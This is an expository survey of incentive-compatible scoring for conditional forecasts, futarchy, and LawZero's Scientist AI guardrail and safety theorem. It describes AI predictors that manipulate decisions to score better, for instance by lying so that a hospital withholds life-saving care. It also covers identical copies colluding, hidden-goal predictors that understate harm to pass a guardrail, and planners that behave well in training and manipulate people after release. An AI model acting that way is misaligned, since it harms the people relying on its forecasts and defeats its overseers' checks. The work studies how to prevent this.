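A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if the reader takes a particular action. The epidemic forecasts for each policy and the pneumonia forecasts for each treatment are examples. Conditional forecasts avoid the problem of forecasts that change their own outcomes. But the predictor can still influence which action the reader chooses, and ordinary scoring rules give it an incentive to do so.

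### A hospital that follows the forecasts

Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the true risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Any forecast above 70% is too high and any other forecast is too low, so retraining moves the forecast back and forth across the threshold. A predictor that minimises its expected Brier loss reports exactly 70%. The patients get no extra care and 90% of them die, but the predictor's expected loss is 0.13, compared with more than 0.41 for any forecast that would get them extra care.

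Suppose the hospital instead asks for two conditional forecasts and chooses whichever option has the lower predicted risk. If the predictor honestly reports 20% with extra care and 90% without it, the hospital provides the care and the predictor's expected loss is 0.16. If the predictor reports 95% with extra care and keeps the 90% forecast without it, the hospital withholds the care and the expected loss falls to 0.09. The predictor gains because the deaths of untreated patients are easier to predict than the survival of treated ones.

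### The impossibility result for one predictor

In 2010, Othman and Sandholm proved that if there is one predictor and the reader always takes the action that looks best, no symmetric scoring rule can ensure both that the reader takes the best action and that the predictor is honest about it. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so swapping the labels "death" and "survival" makes no difference.

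The Brier score rewards predictable results whether they are good or bad, so it gives the predictor an incentive to favor whichever action has the more certain result.

An asymmetric rule can work. Suppose the hospital adds a bonus of 1 point whenever a patient survives. If s is the probability of survival, an honest predictor expects a Brier loss of s(1 − s), so its expected score is now

s − s(1 − s) = s².

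That is 0.64 with extra care and 0.01 without it, so the predictor does better if the hospital gives the care. But the hospital had to decide which outcome was better and by how much. Hudson considers this one of the hardest parts of AI alignment when there are many outcomes to compare. The same difficulty affects a 2020 proposal by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, in which the expert chooses the action and receives a reward proportional to how much the decision maker values the result. Hudson adds that their method can fail if the outcome changes what the decision maker wants or can report.

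### Choosing at random

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, restore honesty by having the decision maker choose at random, with some chance of taking every action. Let d(a) be the probability of taking action a, and S(a) the expected ordinary score for the forecast about it. If the decision maker takes a, the predictor receives its ordinary score divided by d(a). Its expected total is

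Σ d(a) × S(a)/d(a) = Σ S(a).

The probabilities cancel, so the predictor gains nothing by changing them, and it does best by being honest about every action.

Chen and colleagues give the example of a manager who wants to hire the developer more likely to finish a project on time. A market puts the chance at 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B, and traders earn money by improving these forecasts. One trader believes the true chances are 70% and 80%. She can improve only the forecast for A, and she is paid for it only if the manager hires A. She therefore pushes the forecast for B below 70%, and the manager hires the worse developer.

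Under the Brier score, correcting the forecast for A improves the trader's score by 0.01 on average. If the manager chooses at random and divides the scores as above, the trader expects this gain regardless of which developer the manager is more likely to hire. Pushing the forecast for B from 80% to 69% now worsens her expected score by 0.0121, so she leaves that forecast alone.

Chen and colleagues prove that strict honesty about every action requires every action to have some chance of being taken. If the decision maker never takes an action, honest and false forecasts about it get the same score. Making an unattractive action rarer also raises the decision maker's maximum possible payment, since the score for an action taken with a 1% chance is multiplied by 100. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to taking a terrible action at random, and may not know the exact probabilities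 with which they choose. Developers would also need a great deal of training data to see very rare actions. In the hospital, some patients would have to go without care that would probably save them.

### The zero-sum rule

Hudson's solution is to score two or more predictors against each other. With two predictors, if the reader takes action a, the first predictor's score is

S₁ = s(p₁) − s(p₂),

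where p₁ and p₂ are the two forecasts for a, and s is a symmetric, strictly proper scoring rule. The second predictor's score is the negative of this. With more predictors, each one's score is its own ordinary score minus the average of the others' scores.

A predictor can't change its rival's forecast, so for any given action it still does best by being honest. If both are honest, a more predictable action raises both ordinary scores equally and the difference stays at zero, so neither gains by making the world more or less predictable.

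The reader must also follow a rule, which in Hudson's main version is to believe the most favourable forecast for each action and take the action that then looks best. Suppose both predictors tell the hospital that the risk is 95% with extra care and 90% without it. The hospital withholds the care and both predictors score zero. If the second predictor instead reports the true 20% for extra care, the hospital believes it and gives the care. The second predictor's expected loss is 0.16 and the first's is 0.7225, so the second gains 0.5625 by exposing the lie.

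Hudson proves that with at least two predictors, honesty by all of them is an equilibrium, meaning that none can do better by changing its own report alone. In every equilibrium, the reader takes the best action and all the predictors are honest about it. The proof has three steps:

1. An honest predictor never expects less than zero, whichever action the reader takes, because no forecast scores better on average than the truth. The scores add up to zero, so in equilibrium every predictor expects exactly zero.
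2. No predictor makes another action look better than the best action really is. If the reader took such an action, some predictor could report the truth about it without changing the reader's choice, and would expect more than zero.
3. No predictor makes the best action look worse than it is. If one did, another could report the truth, the reader would take the action, and the honest predictor would again expect more than zero.

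The theorem assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities for every action and that each holds the others' reports fixed. It doesn't ensure honesty about actions the reader won't take, because a small lie about those doesn't hurt a predictor's score. A large lie is risky, since a rival could make the action look attractive enough for the reader to choose it, and then win with the better forecast.

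Hudson also proves that a symmetric rule achieves this for all reasonable preferences only if it is zero-sum in this way, so incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

### Other ways to use the forecasts

A reader who does not want to ignore the less favourable forecasts can instead average the two predictors' forecasts. This works if the reader's preferences satisfy the independence axiom, which requires that mixing two options with the same third option never reverses the preference between them. With three or more predictors, a single honest one may be unable to shift the average far enough to get the best action chosen. The 2024 preprint of Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* gives two remedies. The predictors can form coalitions, so that all but one correct the average together, or the reader can occasionally leave out one predictor at random.

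A reader who always chooses an action the predictors disagree about can get strict honesty about every action. But this requires the predictors to have perfect knowledge, because even slight errors in their forecasts leave the reader choosing at random. To avoid risking a terrible action, the reader can instead randomise only among actions they would be willing to take. In equilibrium, the forecasts for all of those actions are honest.

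A predictor can influence the outcome when actions are described vaguely. In one of Hudson's examples, someone asks for forecasts about several restaurants without saying what they would order. A predictor can then steer them to a cheap dish by forecasting that they won't enjoy the meal. Describing actions in more detail reduces this influence but increases the number of options. Hudson shows that the reader can repeatedly split the options into two groups and choose between them, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand actions. The reader could also ask a predictor which action they will choose, and then compare that action with all the rest in a single step.

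### The experiments

Hudson tested the rule in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network determined the true probability of each outcome. A decision maker with random preferences usually chose the actions that looked better, but sometimes chose others. Hudson deliberately rewarded manipulation by training the predictors through the effect of their forecasts on this choice.

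The first experiment compared ordinary training with two zero-sum versions. In one, the model competed against an identical copy of itself. In the other, Hudson used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, to get two slightly different forecasts from the same model. Ordinary training produced the most accurate forecasts for the actions the decision maker took, because the model steered the decision maker towards predictable actions. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's utility stopped improving. Under both zero-sum versions, accuracy and utility kept rising. The differences from ordinary training were statistically significant.

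In the second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the decision maker's choice. Competition against an identical copy reduced the manipulation about as well as a stop-gradient on that choice, since the two methods produce nearly the same updates. The dropout version worked faster and reached higher accuracy and utility. Hudson suggests that slight disagreements help because the more accurate forecaster gains when the disputed action is chosen. Several changes to the set-up, including using the Brier score and averaging the forecasts, made no major difference.

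A predictor can be trained against an identical copy of itself because the training software holds the copy's forecast constant when calculating the gradient. Otherwise the gradient would be zero, since the two scores always cancel.

### The bank run under the zero-sum rule

Conditional forecasts are most useful when one person or organisation reads them and acts. Thousands of depositors react to the forecasts in the bank run, and nobody could ask for a separate forecast for every combination of their choices. But developers can still apply the zero-sum rule to the two public forecasts, p and q. The first copy's score is then the second copy's expected Brier loss minus its own:

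D = 2f(p − q) − p² + q².

Substituting f = 0.2 + 0.2p + 0.2q gives

D = (0.4p − 0.6p²) − (0.4q − 0.6q²).

If the first copy treats q as fixed, only the first bracket matters to it, which is largest at p = 1/3 whatever q is. The same holds for the second copy, so both report 1/3, which is accurate. Under the ordinary Brier score, they would report 0.25.

The incentive to influence the outcome disappears only because the two reports agree. Suppose the second copy always reports 0. If the first copy reports 0.25, its report is accurate and it expects to win by 0.0625. If it reports 1/3 instead, the risk of a run rises from 25% to 26.7% and its expected margin rises to 0.0667, because the higher risk lowers the second copy's expected score.

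Here too, the rule provides only accuracy. With the higher base rate of 0.4, both copies report 2/3 and the risk stays at 67%.

### Copies that expect to match

Now suppose each copy treats the other's report as equal to its own. Then q = p, and D = 0 for every p. Reports of 0, 1/3 and 1 all receive the same score, so the rule gives the copies no incentive to choose one report over another.

| What each copy assumes | Report under the Brier score | Report under the zero-sum rule |
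|---|---|---|
| The other's report is fixed | 0.25 | 1/3 |
| The other's report will match | 0 | any |

This result is a calculation for the bank run example and doesn't contradict Hudson's theorems, in which each predictor chooses the best report given what the others report. However, the scores would also cancel for any two forecasters that always make the same forecast. In the hospital example, a predictor could gain 0.5625 by exposing a shared lie, but only if its rival kept lying, so a copy that expects its rival to switch to the truth too expects to gain nothing.

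Hudson's results on coalitions don't solve this problem. Cooperation supports honesty there because all the predictors but one can expose the remaining liar and take points from it. When all the predictors act together, no predictor is left outside the group to take points from.

The zero-sum rule still improves on the ordinary Brier score here, because matching copies no longer gain by both reporting 0. But it doesn't reward them for honesty either, so even a very weak outside motive could determine what they report. If the match is imperfect, some incentive for honesty remains. Suppose a copy thinks there is a 90% chance that the other will match its report and a 10% chance that the other will report 1/3 regardless. Reporting 0 then lowers its expected score by 0.0067, compared with 0.0667 if the other were certain to report 1/3. The best report is still 1/3, but an outside benefit of 0.01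 for reporting 0 would change that.

Two different models would be less likely to give matching reports, but they might have different information. Suppose the second predictor in the hospital example has no information and always reports 50%, and the hospital averages the forecasts. The second predictor's expected loss is 0.25 whatever happens. If the first predictor reports honestly, the patients get extra care and its expected loss is 0.09 lower than the second's. If it reports a 95% risk with extra care, the averages are 72.5% with the care and 70% without it. The hospital then withholds the care, and the first predictor's expected loss is 0.16 lower than the second's.

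Hudson regards differences in knowledge as an open problem, though a less worrying one when both forecasts come from the same model. Two copies that follow CDT each treat the other's report as fixed, so they would meet both of the theorem's assumptions if they also knew the true probabilities. The scoring rule then removes the benefit of causal influence, and CDT makes the copies ignore acausal influence.

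### Decision markets and evidential reasoning

How a reader chooses between conditional forecasts also implies a decision theory. In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which separate markets estimate the result of each possible decision. According to his post *Futarchy Details*, his main example was the effect of concealed-carry laws on murder rates. He later extended the idea to running a whole government, a system he calls futarchy.

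Bets on an option pay out only if the decision maker chooses it, so the price estimates P(Y | D = d), the probability of an outcome given that choice. EDT uses the same kind of probability, so anyone who followed such prices in Newcomb's problem would one-box. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* credits Oesterheld with noticing in 2017 that futarchy implements EDT, and Anders_H with showing the same result in a toy example in 2015. Oesterheld (2018) proves in *Doing what has worked well in the past* that an agent that repeats whatever has gone well also ends up following EDT.

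This is a problem when something else influences both the decision and the outcome. Suppose officials are considering whether to guarantee the deposits of a bank that is equally likely to be weak or sound. Traders don't know which it is, but the officials will find out before they decide. They guarantee the deposits 90% of the time if the bank is weak and 10% of the time if it is sound. With hypothetical figures, the probabilities of a run are:

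| | With a guarantee | Without a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Weak bank | 40% | 60% |
| Sound bank | 5% | 10% |
| Market price | 36.5% | 15% |
| Causal estimate, P(run \| do(D = d)) | 22.5% | 35% |

The guarantee lowers the risk for both kinds of bank, but the prices make it look harmful because traders who learn that officials have guaranteed the deposits can infer that the bank is probably weak. Officials who trusted the prices would withhold a guarantee that helps.

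In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson calls this "decision selection bias" and attributes it to information that may come out after the market sets its prices and may then influence the decision. One remedy is to decide as soon as the prices are set, before anyone learns more. The officials could also publish what they know while people are still trading.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues, more pessimistically, that traders can profit by using these markets to bet on how well an organisation is doing in general, while the resulting bad policies harm the organisation.

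Randomising some decisions removes the bias more directly. Suppose the officials decide 5% of cases by coin toss and cancel all bets on the others. A coin toss gives no evidence about the bank, so the prices become 22.5% with a guarantee and 35% without one. In a causal graph, the coin toss deletes the arrow from the bank's condition to the decision, as an intervention would. The officials can then use these prices in the other 95% of cases, along with whatever they know about the bank. The drawback is that half of the coin tosses leave a bank without a guarantee that would have made a run less likely.

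## Scientist AI and training without feedback from consequences

Scientist AI is a proposed system that makes predictions without a stake in their effects. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a safer alternative to AI agents that plan and act on their own. Yoshua Bengio now leads work on the design at LawZero, a nonprofit. Zero-sum scoring changes how developers compare forecasts, whereas LawZero wants to keep everything that happens after a forecast out of the training signal.

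LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the problem using a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and also has to predict the result. He can guarantee an accurate forecast by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a training process that would never reward this, and gives a mathematical argument that the resulting system is unlikely to be dangerous.

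### Separating facts from claims

The central component is the Predictor. It takes a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x. In LawZero's example, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the estimate is 0.05.

The Predictor's training target is a Bayesian posterior. This starts from a prior P₀, which assigns a probability to every causal model of the world and favours simple ones, and updates it on a fixed dataset D:

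P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D).

The prior and the data determine this number, so each question has one correct answer, although no computer could calculate it exactly. That answer can still be wrong about the world if the data are poor. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it approximates this number without regard to the effects of its answers.

Ordinary language models learn from text that people wrote for their own purposes, so a model may learn to imitate those purposes. LawZero's remedy is contextualization, which means rewriting the training data before the Predictor is trained on it. Measurements, program outputs and proven theorems become factual statements. Everything else becomes a communication act, a record that someone said something at a certain time and place. For example, one record might state that the Flat Earth Society's website claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly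 accelerating upwards. The record would be true even though the claim is false. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) points out that if such claims flooded the internet, a model trained on the rewritten data would learn more about the people making them, without having to conclude that the Earth is flat.

The truth of each claim becomes a latent variable, which the Predictor never observes and must infer from the rest of the evidence. A second component, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that might account for a record. When the record is that someone asserted X, the Explainer must include X itself among its proposals, so the Predictor has to estimate whether X is true as well as who would say it. This trains the Predictor on factual questions in subjects where almost all the data are claims.

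Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it. They also assume that the Predictor will understand factual questions as people intend them. Fornasiere and colleagues would let the public ask only factual questions, and none about how agents behave. Otherwise someone could ask what an expert chemist would do in their position and get the expert's plan as a prediction.

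### Forecasts that affect their own outcomes

The Predictor has to model how people react to forecasts, including its own. Fornasiere and colleagues propose to train it on questions of the form "what would the probability of this event be if you published q?", for many values of q. The question fixes the published forecast at q, so the Predictor's answer cannot change the outcome it describes.

In the bank run, the correct reply to a question that assumes both copies publish q is 0.2 + 0.4q. An oracle that maximises its Brier score would publish 0, but a Predictor that replied 0 to every such question would be wrong by between 20 and 60 percentage points and would gain nothing by it.

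A separate program, the scaffold, decides what to publish. It looks for a fixed point of the Predictor's replies:

q = Q(run | do(publish q)).

In the bank run, the only such number is 1/3. If no number qualifies, the scaffold can publish the number with the smallest gap between the two sides. In the epidemic example, any forecast above one half leads to few cases and any other forecast leads to many, so the scaffold would publish one half and be wrong by 50 points.

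The newspaper example has three accurate forecasts, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to choose the forecast with the least predicted harm, 0.1, if people have written down and audited the rule it uses. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a choice that ignores consequences, such as the answer that commits the least about the future. If that means the least certain forecast, the newspaper would publish 0.6. The choice of rule therefore changes the risk of a run by 50 percentage points.

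Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such questions accurately is an open problem. A fixed dataset may contain few cases in which the Predictor's own forecasts changed anything. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding small artificial cases in which a published prediction affects the result.

### The definition of consequence-invariance

Under the informal version of consequence-invariance, no part of training may reward, penalise or select a predictor because of the effects of deploying it. This excludes reinforcement learning on real-world results. It also excludes keeping whichever saved version makes the fewest errors after release, which can reward influence even when ordinary training does not. A company that followed the rule strictly could not keep whichever version its customers liked best, either. Developers may record what happened after release and add it to the dataset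 for a later training run, but may not use those outcomes to choose between future predictors.

The formal definition uses rearrangements of possible futures. Let σ be a one-to-one rearrangement of possible worlds that leaves the past as it was and preserves the prior probability of every event. Swapping heads and tails for a fair coin that someone will toss tomorrow is a simple example. Let σy be the statement that y turns into, so that "heads" becomes "tails", and let σQ be the predictor that answers each question (y | x) as Q answers (σy | σx). Bengio and colleagues define consequence-invariance for predictors, training objectives and training processes. In each case the condition must hold for every σ:

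- A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).
- An objective J is consequence-invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ).
- A training process is consequence-invariant if an update from Q to Q′ is exactly as likely as an update from σQ to σQ′.

An objective that gave extra credit to predictors whose answers helped someone win a bet on heads would fail the invariance test, because swapping heads and tails would move the credit to different predictors. Bengio and colleagues prove that the Bayesian posterior passes, because it assigns equal probabilities to any two futures that the prior and the past do not distinguish. They require invariance only of the objective and the training process. A partly trained predictor makes asymmetric errors and would almost certainly fail the test.

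They illustrate the definition with a number that starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. The chance of an upward step equals the published forecast if that forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in this range is accurate, so accuracy alone would not stop a predictor from steering the number. The predictor could move it to 10 by forecasting a 75% chance of an upward step whenever the number is below 10 and a 25% chance whenever it is above.

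Consequence-invariance rules this out. Swapping up and down is one of the permitted rearrangements, so the forecast of an upward step at 5 must equal the forecast of a downward step at −5. A predictor that steers the number towards 10 forecasts 75% for the first and 25% for the second, so it fails. But a predictor that always pushes the number back towards 0 treats up and down alike, so it passes. A predictor can therefore satisfy the definition and still control the outcome, provided that swapping up and down leaves its target unchanged. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

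### The guardrail

Before publishing an answer, the scaffold asks the Predictor how likely some harmful event H would be if it released the answer, and how likely H would be if it released nothing. The designers choose H. The guardrail compares the two probabilities on a scale of log-odds, where logit(P) = ln(P / (1 − P)):

Δ = logit Q(H | c, do(release q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(release nothing)).

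Here c is the context of the request. If Δ reaches a threshold α, the scaffold returns "no prediction".

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. If the chance of harm would otherwise be 1%, Δ is −0.85 − (−4.60) = 3.75, and the scaffold withholds the answer under any threshold below that.

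Log-odds measure relative increases in risk. A threshold of 1 would allow an answer that raises the risk of harm from 10% to 23% but block one that raises it from one to three in a million. Bengio and colleagues set a minimum value for the probabilities in their safety analysis, which removes the most extreme cases.

The comparison also depends on silence being safe, which it may not be, for example when a patient urgently needs a dosage. In the bank run, depositors who learned that the system withholds alarming forecasts might take its silence as a warning. Bengio and colleagues say that such settings need a separate analysis.

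### The safety theorem

The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm. A Predictor with a hidden goal could get harmful answers past the guardrail by giving them low estimates of harm. The safety theorem limits the probability that training produces such a Predictor.

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its released answers, taken together, raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. They measure this increase using the Bayesian posterior, so the theorem does not cover harms that the available data give no reason to expect.

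The theorem groups Predictors into narrow bands by their training loss. R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band when developers initialise the networks at random. C is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction within a band. At every step of training,

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

The proof is that the fraction of dangerous Predictors within each band is at most C × R, so the average over all bands is also at most C × R. For example, if R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion. The result is reassuring only to the extent that there is evidence that R and C are small.

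The argument that R is small relies on how much coordination a serious harm would require. Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor acting as a guardrail for a mental health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users over 100 critical messages each, so the Predictor would have to misjudge 10,000 messages as safe. If 1% of Predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction that made all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues present this calculation only as an illustration, since the theorem does not assume independence. Bengio (2025) similarly claims in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that agentic predictors take up an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors.

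Dangerous Predictors have to be rare among the few networks that predict well. Rarity among random networks isn't enough, since nearly all of those predict badly and could not carry out a plan anyway. Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous Predictors are rare among good ones, using a geometric model in which every query is a dimension and a Predictor's errors point in some direction. If all directions are equally common within a band, the share of the error that falls on m harm-related dimensions out of d averages m/d, and much larger shares are extremely unlikely. Suppose there are 10,000 dimensions, 100 of them related to harm, and a Predictor is dangerous only if at least 5% of its error falls on those 100. For a single pattern of harmful errors, their formula then puts the dangerous fraction below 10⁻⁸⁹. But the argument provides no protection if the errors of real networks tend to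 fall on questions about harm, so that 5% is a typical share, and Bengio and colleagues note that it can fail in this way.

The case for a small C relies on consequence-invariance. Training penalises each wrong estimate of harm as an error, and Bengio and colleagues require a minimum share of training questions to be about harm. Training does not reward a set of underestimates for jointly bringing about H. It could still favour dangerous Predictors if they happened to share some feature that it rewards. One could look for this by checking whether gradients or other quantities available during training predict which of several Predictors with similar losses are dangerous.

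The overall safety argument also assumes that the guardrail would be adequate if the Predictor matched the posterior exactly, and that nobody has manipulated the dataset. It does not cover misuse by people, honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power, or agents that developers build on top of the Predictor.

### Whether invariant training produces a blind predictor

Consequence-invariance is a property of training, while consequence-blindness is a property of the decision procedure that training produces, and the first does not guarantee the second. Suppose one Predictor approximates the posterior on every question, while another does so on all the training questions but pursues a goal after release. This is a case of underspecification, because both have the same training loss. Consequence-invariant training does not favor the Predictor with the goal, but it does not select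 against it either.

If training reached zero loss on every possible question, the Predictor would match the posterior everywhere, leaving no room for a hidden goal. Real training stops earlier, so Bengio and colleagues need the theorem. It bounds how often the Predictor is dangerous, without settling whether the Predictor ignores consequences. A Predictor that takes consequences into account but never does much harm therefore counts as safe, and so does one that steers a number towards 0.

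The complete system is designed to take consequences into account. The guardrail withholds answers because of their effects, and the scaffold may choose between accurate forecasts for the same reason. LawZero aims to confine this use of consequences to a program that people can read, and to keep it out of the Predictor's weights, where they can't easily find it. In the bank run, the scaffold publishes either the honest forecast of 1/3 or nothing. It never publishes a false forecast of 0 to calm the depositors, even though that would make a run less likely.

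### Answers to different queries

The two copies in the bank run also show how the design handles acausal influence. Bengio and colleagues define each published answer as a variable that belongs to a query, whichever machine answers it. If both copies receive an identical query, setting its answer changes both forecasts, much as FDT would recommend. If the queries differ even slightly in wording, their answers are separate variables. The guardrail then changes one answer without changing the rule for answering all other queries, so it measures only the effect of that answer, as CDT does.

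This can make the guardrail miss a harm. Suppose H is a run in the version of the bank run with a base rate of 0.4, and depositors who get no forecast act as if they had seen a forecast of 25%. The risk is 1/2 if both copies stay silent and 2/3 if both publish the accurate forecast, so publishing doubles the odds of a run. With more copies, each has an equal share of the readers.

| Queries | Δ for each answer | Increase in log-odds from all answers |
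|---|---|---|
| Both copies get the same query | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Two copies get different queries | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| A hundred copies get different queries | 0.0075 | 0.69 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail withholds the forecast if both copies get the same query, but releases it if someone has reworded one of them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable risk, and suggest dividing a total risk budget among answers. If a budget of 0.5 covers a hundred answers, each may add only 0.005, and the guardrail again withholds them. Dividing the budget this way requires a limit on how many related answers the system will give.

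The definition of a dangerous Predictor does not have this gap, because it compares the complete set of released answers with silence on every query. It therefore counts harm from answers that support one another, even if none of them causes another. The comparison resembles MacDermott and colleagues' version of FDT, in which the agent intervenes on its whole decision rule. But it appears only in the theorem, and the deployed guardrail doesn't calculate it.

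Acausal dependence also bears on whether R is small. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a further protection against long-term strategies. But answers from the same weights can support each other without memory, like the forecasts of a myopic predictor that expects its other instances to reason as it does. The calculation for the chatbot guardrail treats its 10,000 mistakes as independent. If a single learned rule could produce all of them, R would depend on how common that rule is among accurate Predictors, and would be at least 10⁻⁶ if one in a million had it.

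The guarantee also covers only one Predictor. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether it still holds when several Predictors interact, as they would if competing companies each ran their own.

### Whether good predictors become consequentialists

In this debate, a consequentialist system is one that pursues its objective by any effective route, including manipulating people or taking over its own hardware. The LessWrong post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a set of working notes, argues that training a sufficiently general predictor may produce such a system even if the training data are fixed and nobody acts on the predictor's outputs during training.

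According to the post, a general, capable predictor has to allocate its attention and computation well, and training shapes thousands of these choices per second to improve its predictions. If the predictor later becomes able to get more computing power by breaking into other machines, or to make its forecasts come true by manipulating people, using those abilities would be a natural extension of what it has learned. The post presents this as a default expectation, doesn't claim to prove it, and offers no fix.

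A commenter replies that gradient descent improves a predictor in small steps, so a perfect planner would have to develop from an imperfect one. An imperfect planner would sometimes mistake training for deployment and give a less accurate answer to influence the world. In training, that answer would only raise its loss, and the next update would weaken the planning. The commenter adds that a predictor could equally well learn to behave normally in training and then, after release, crash or show a picture of a paperclip. All of these behaviors fit the training data, so that fit is no reason to expect planning in particular.

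The post's author answers that the planner might never make the revealing mistake. While it is weak, it doesn't know how to influence anything, so it behaves just like a harmless predictor. Once it understands its situation, it deliberately behaves well until it is released. The commenter thinks this is less likely because a system that plans to change the world and avoid detection is more complicated than one that does neither. The author accepts that the outcome depends on which solutions training tends to find, but does not claim to know which those are.

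They also disagree about whether a predictor could benefit from making the world more random. If no rival could predict better than chance, a predictor that only matched chance would look as good as the best of them. The commenter replies that this state would be unstable because, as long as any pattern remained, gradient descent would reinforce finding it but not destroying it.

LawZero's design strengthens the commenter's argument. Throughout training, consequence-invariance removes any reward that could offset the loss from an inaccurate answer. Bengio and colleagues also distinguish predicting what agents do from being an agent. The Predictor may model how a strategist would deceive people, just as it models the weather. The scaffold carries out any active steps a task requires, such as searching a database. If a learned component selects those steps, only a closer match to the posterior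 should count as success.

None of this rules out a planner that never makes a mistake in training. Bengio and colleagues reply that a planner hidden in the weights would still have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way, which the theorem treats as rare regardless of the cause. They also expect that a misleading explanation would tend to contradict the Predictor's other answers and raise its loss, because the Explainer has to state the reasons behind a prediction in words and the Predictor has to assign a probability to each. They concede that a network might hold beliefs that never appear in such statements.

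The two sides therefore disagree about what proportion of accurate predictors plan in this way. If the post is right that generality and consequentialism occur together, planners could be common in the low-loss bands that a useful Predictor must reach, and R could be large. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect the opposite, but they acknowledge that nobody has shown this for any specific kind of harm.

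### Cost, timing and evidence

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for a podcast, reports that critics doubt that the approach would be that technically solid in practice. They also argue that Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter, because the leading AI models are improving quickly and are expensive to match. Wiblin says the biggest practical objection used to be that customers want agents, but that Bengio believes newer research can turn the honest predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees.

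On cost, Bengio says in the 80,000 Hours interview that the design requires changing only the training objective and the way developers process the data. Bengio and colleagues also argue that a Predictor could in principle predict as well as an ordinary language model with the same architecture, data and computing power, but they have not tested this. Building one could still be expensive. Developers would have to contextualise an enormous body of text, and the safety argument calls for training the Predictor from scratch, because an existing language model may already have learned to imitate human goals.

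Bengio and colleagues report no experiments in their paper, which LawZero released in July 2026. In March, Fornasiere and colleagues had said that the work was under way and that they planned to test each component. Researchers could fine-tune an existing language model on contextualised data and compare its honesty and accuracy with the original's, which would be relatively cheap. They could also ask the model matching pairs of questions, one about whether a claim is true and one about whether people would make it, to check that it distinguishes the two.

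The theorem's main assumption is harder to test. Bengio and colleagues propose to train many Predictors from different random starting points, group them by loss and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many dangerous Predictors in a single group would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not confirm it, because no feasible search could distinguish a fraction of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ from one in a billion.

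## Which decision procedures trained systems follow

Developers who train a system on rewards usually don't choose a decision theory for it. The system may still come to act as CDT or EDT recommends, depending on how its rewards vary with its choices. Researchers have studied this by proving theorems about simple learners and testing language models.

### Predicting the act or the policy

A value-based learner keeps an estimate of the reward each action brings and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. If it faces Newcomb's problem thousands of times, and the predictor foresees each choice with 99% accuracy, one-boxing brings far more money on average, so the learner comes to one-box. The averages already reflect the correlation between its choices and the predictions, so it doesn't have to reason about evidence.

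Mayer, Feldmaier and Shen tested basic learners on a version of Newcomb's problem and a prisoner's dilemma in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016). In both, the learners settled on the action with the highest expected utility. They explain that reinforcement learning maximises average reward, and suggest adding techniques from causal decision theory (CDT) where that is undesirable.

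The result is different if the predictor foresees only the learner's policy, the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues think this version is more realistic for AI systems (*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, 2021). Even if a program chooses its actions pseudo-randomly, someone who has read its code still knows the probabilities.

In their example, the transparent box contains 5 and the opaque box contains either 10 or nothing. Let x be the probability that the learner one-boxes, which is also the probability that the predictor fills the opaque box. One-boxing is then worth 10x on average and two-boxing 10x + 5. Two-boxing is better by 5 whatever x is, so the learner does it more and more often. But as x falls, both options become worth less. The average reward of the whole policy is

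x × 10x + (1 − x)(10x + 5) = 5 + 5x,

which is 10 for a learner that always one-boxes and 5 for one that always two-boxes. The learner ends up with 5, although it correctly estimated the value of each action along the way.

In this version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor can't tell when the learner will choose at random. An occasional random choice works like an intervention, so the learner learns only what its action causes. It two-boxes, as causal decision theory (CDT) recommends, without a model of cause and effect.

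Bell and colleagues give a practical example with self-driving cars. Suppose a car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers can't tell which it has chosen. The careful days may turn out better. But if all cars of this type always drive carefully, other drivers learn to cut in front of them, and they take much longer to arrive. Bell and colleagues note that people have reportedly bullied timid self-driving cars in this way.

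### Ratifiable policies

Let π be a policy and q(a | π) the expected reward of action a for an agent that follows π. The policy is strongly ratifiable if every action a that it ever takes satisfies

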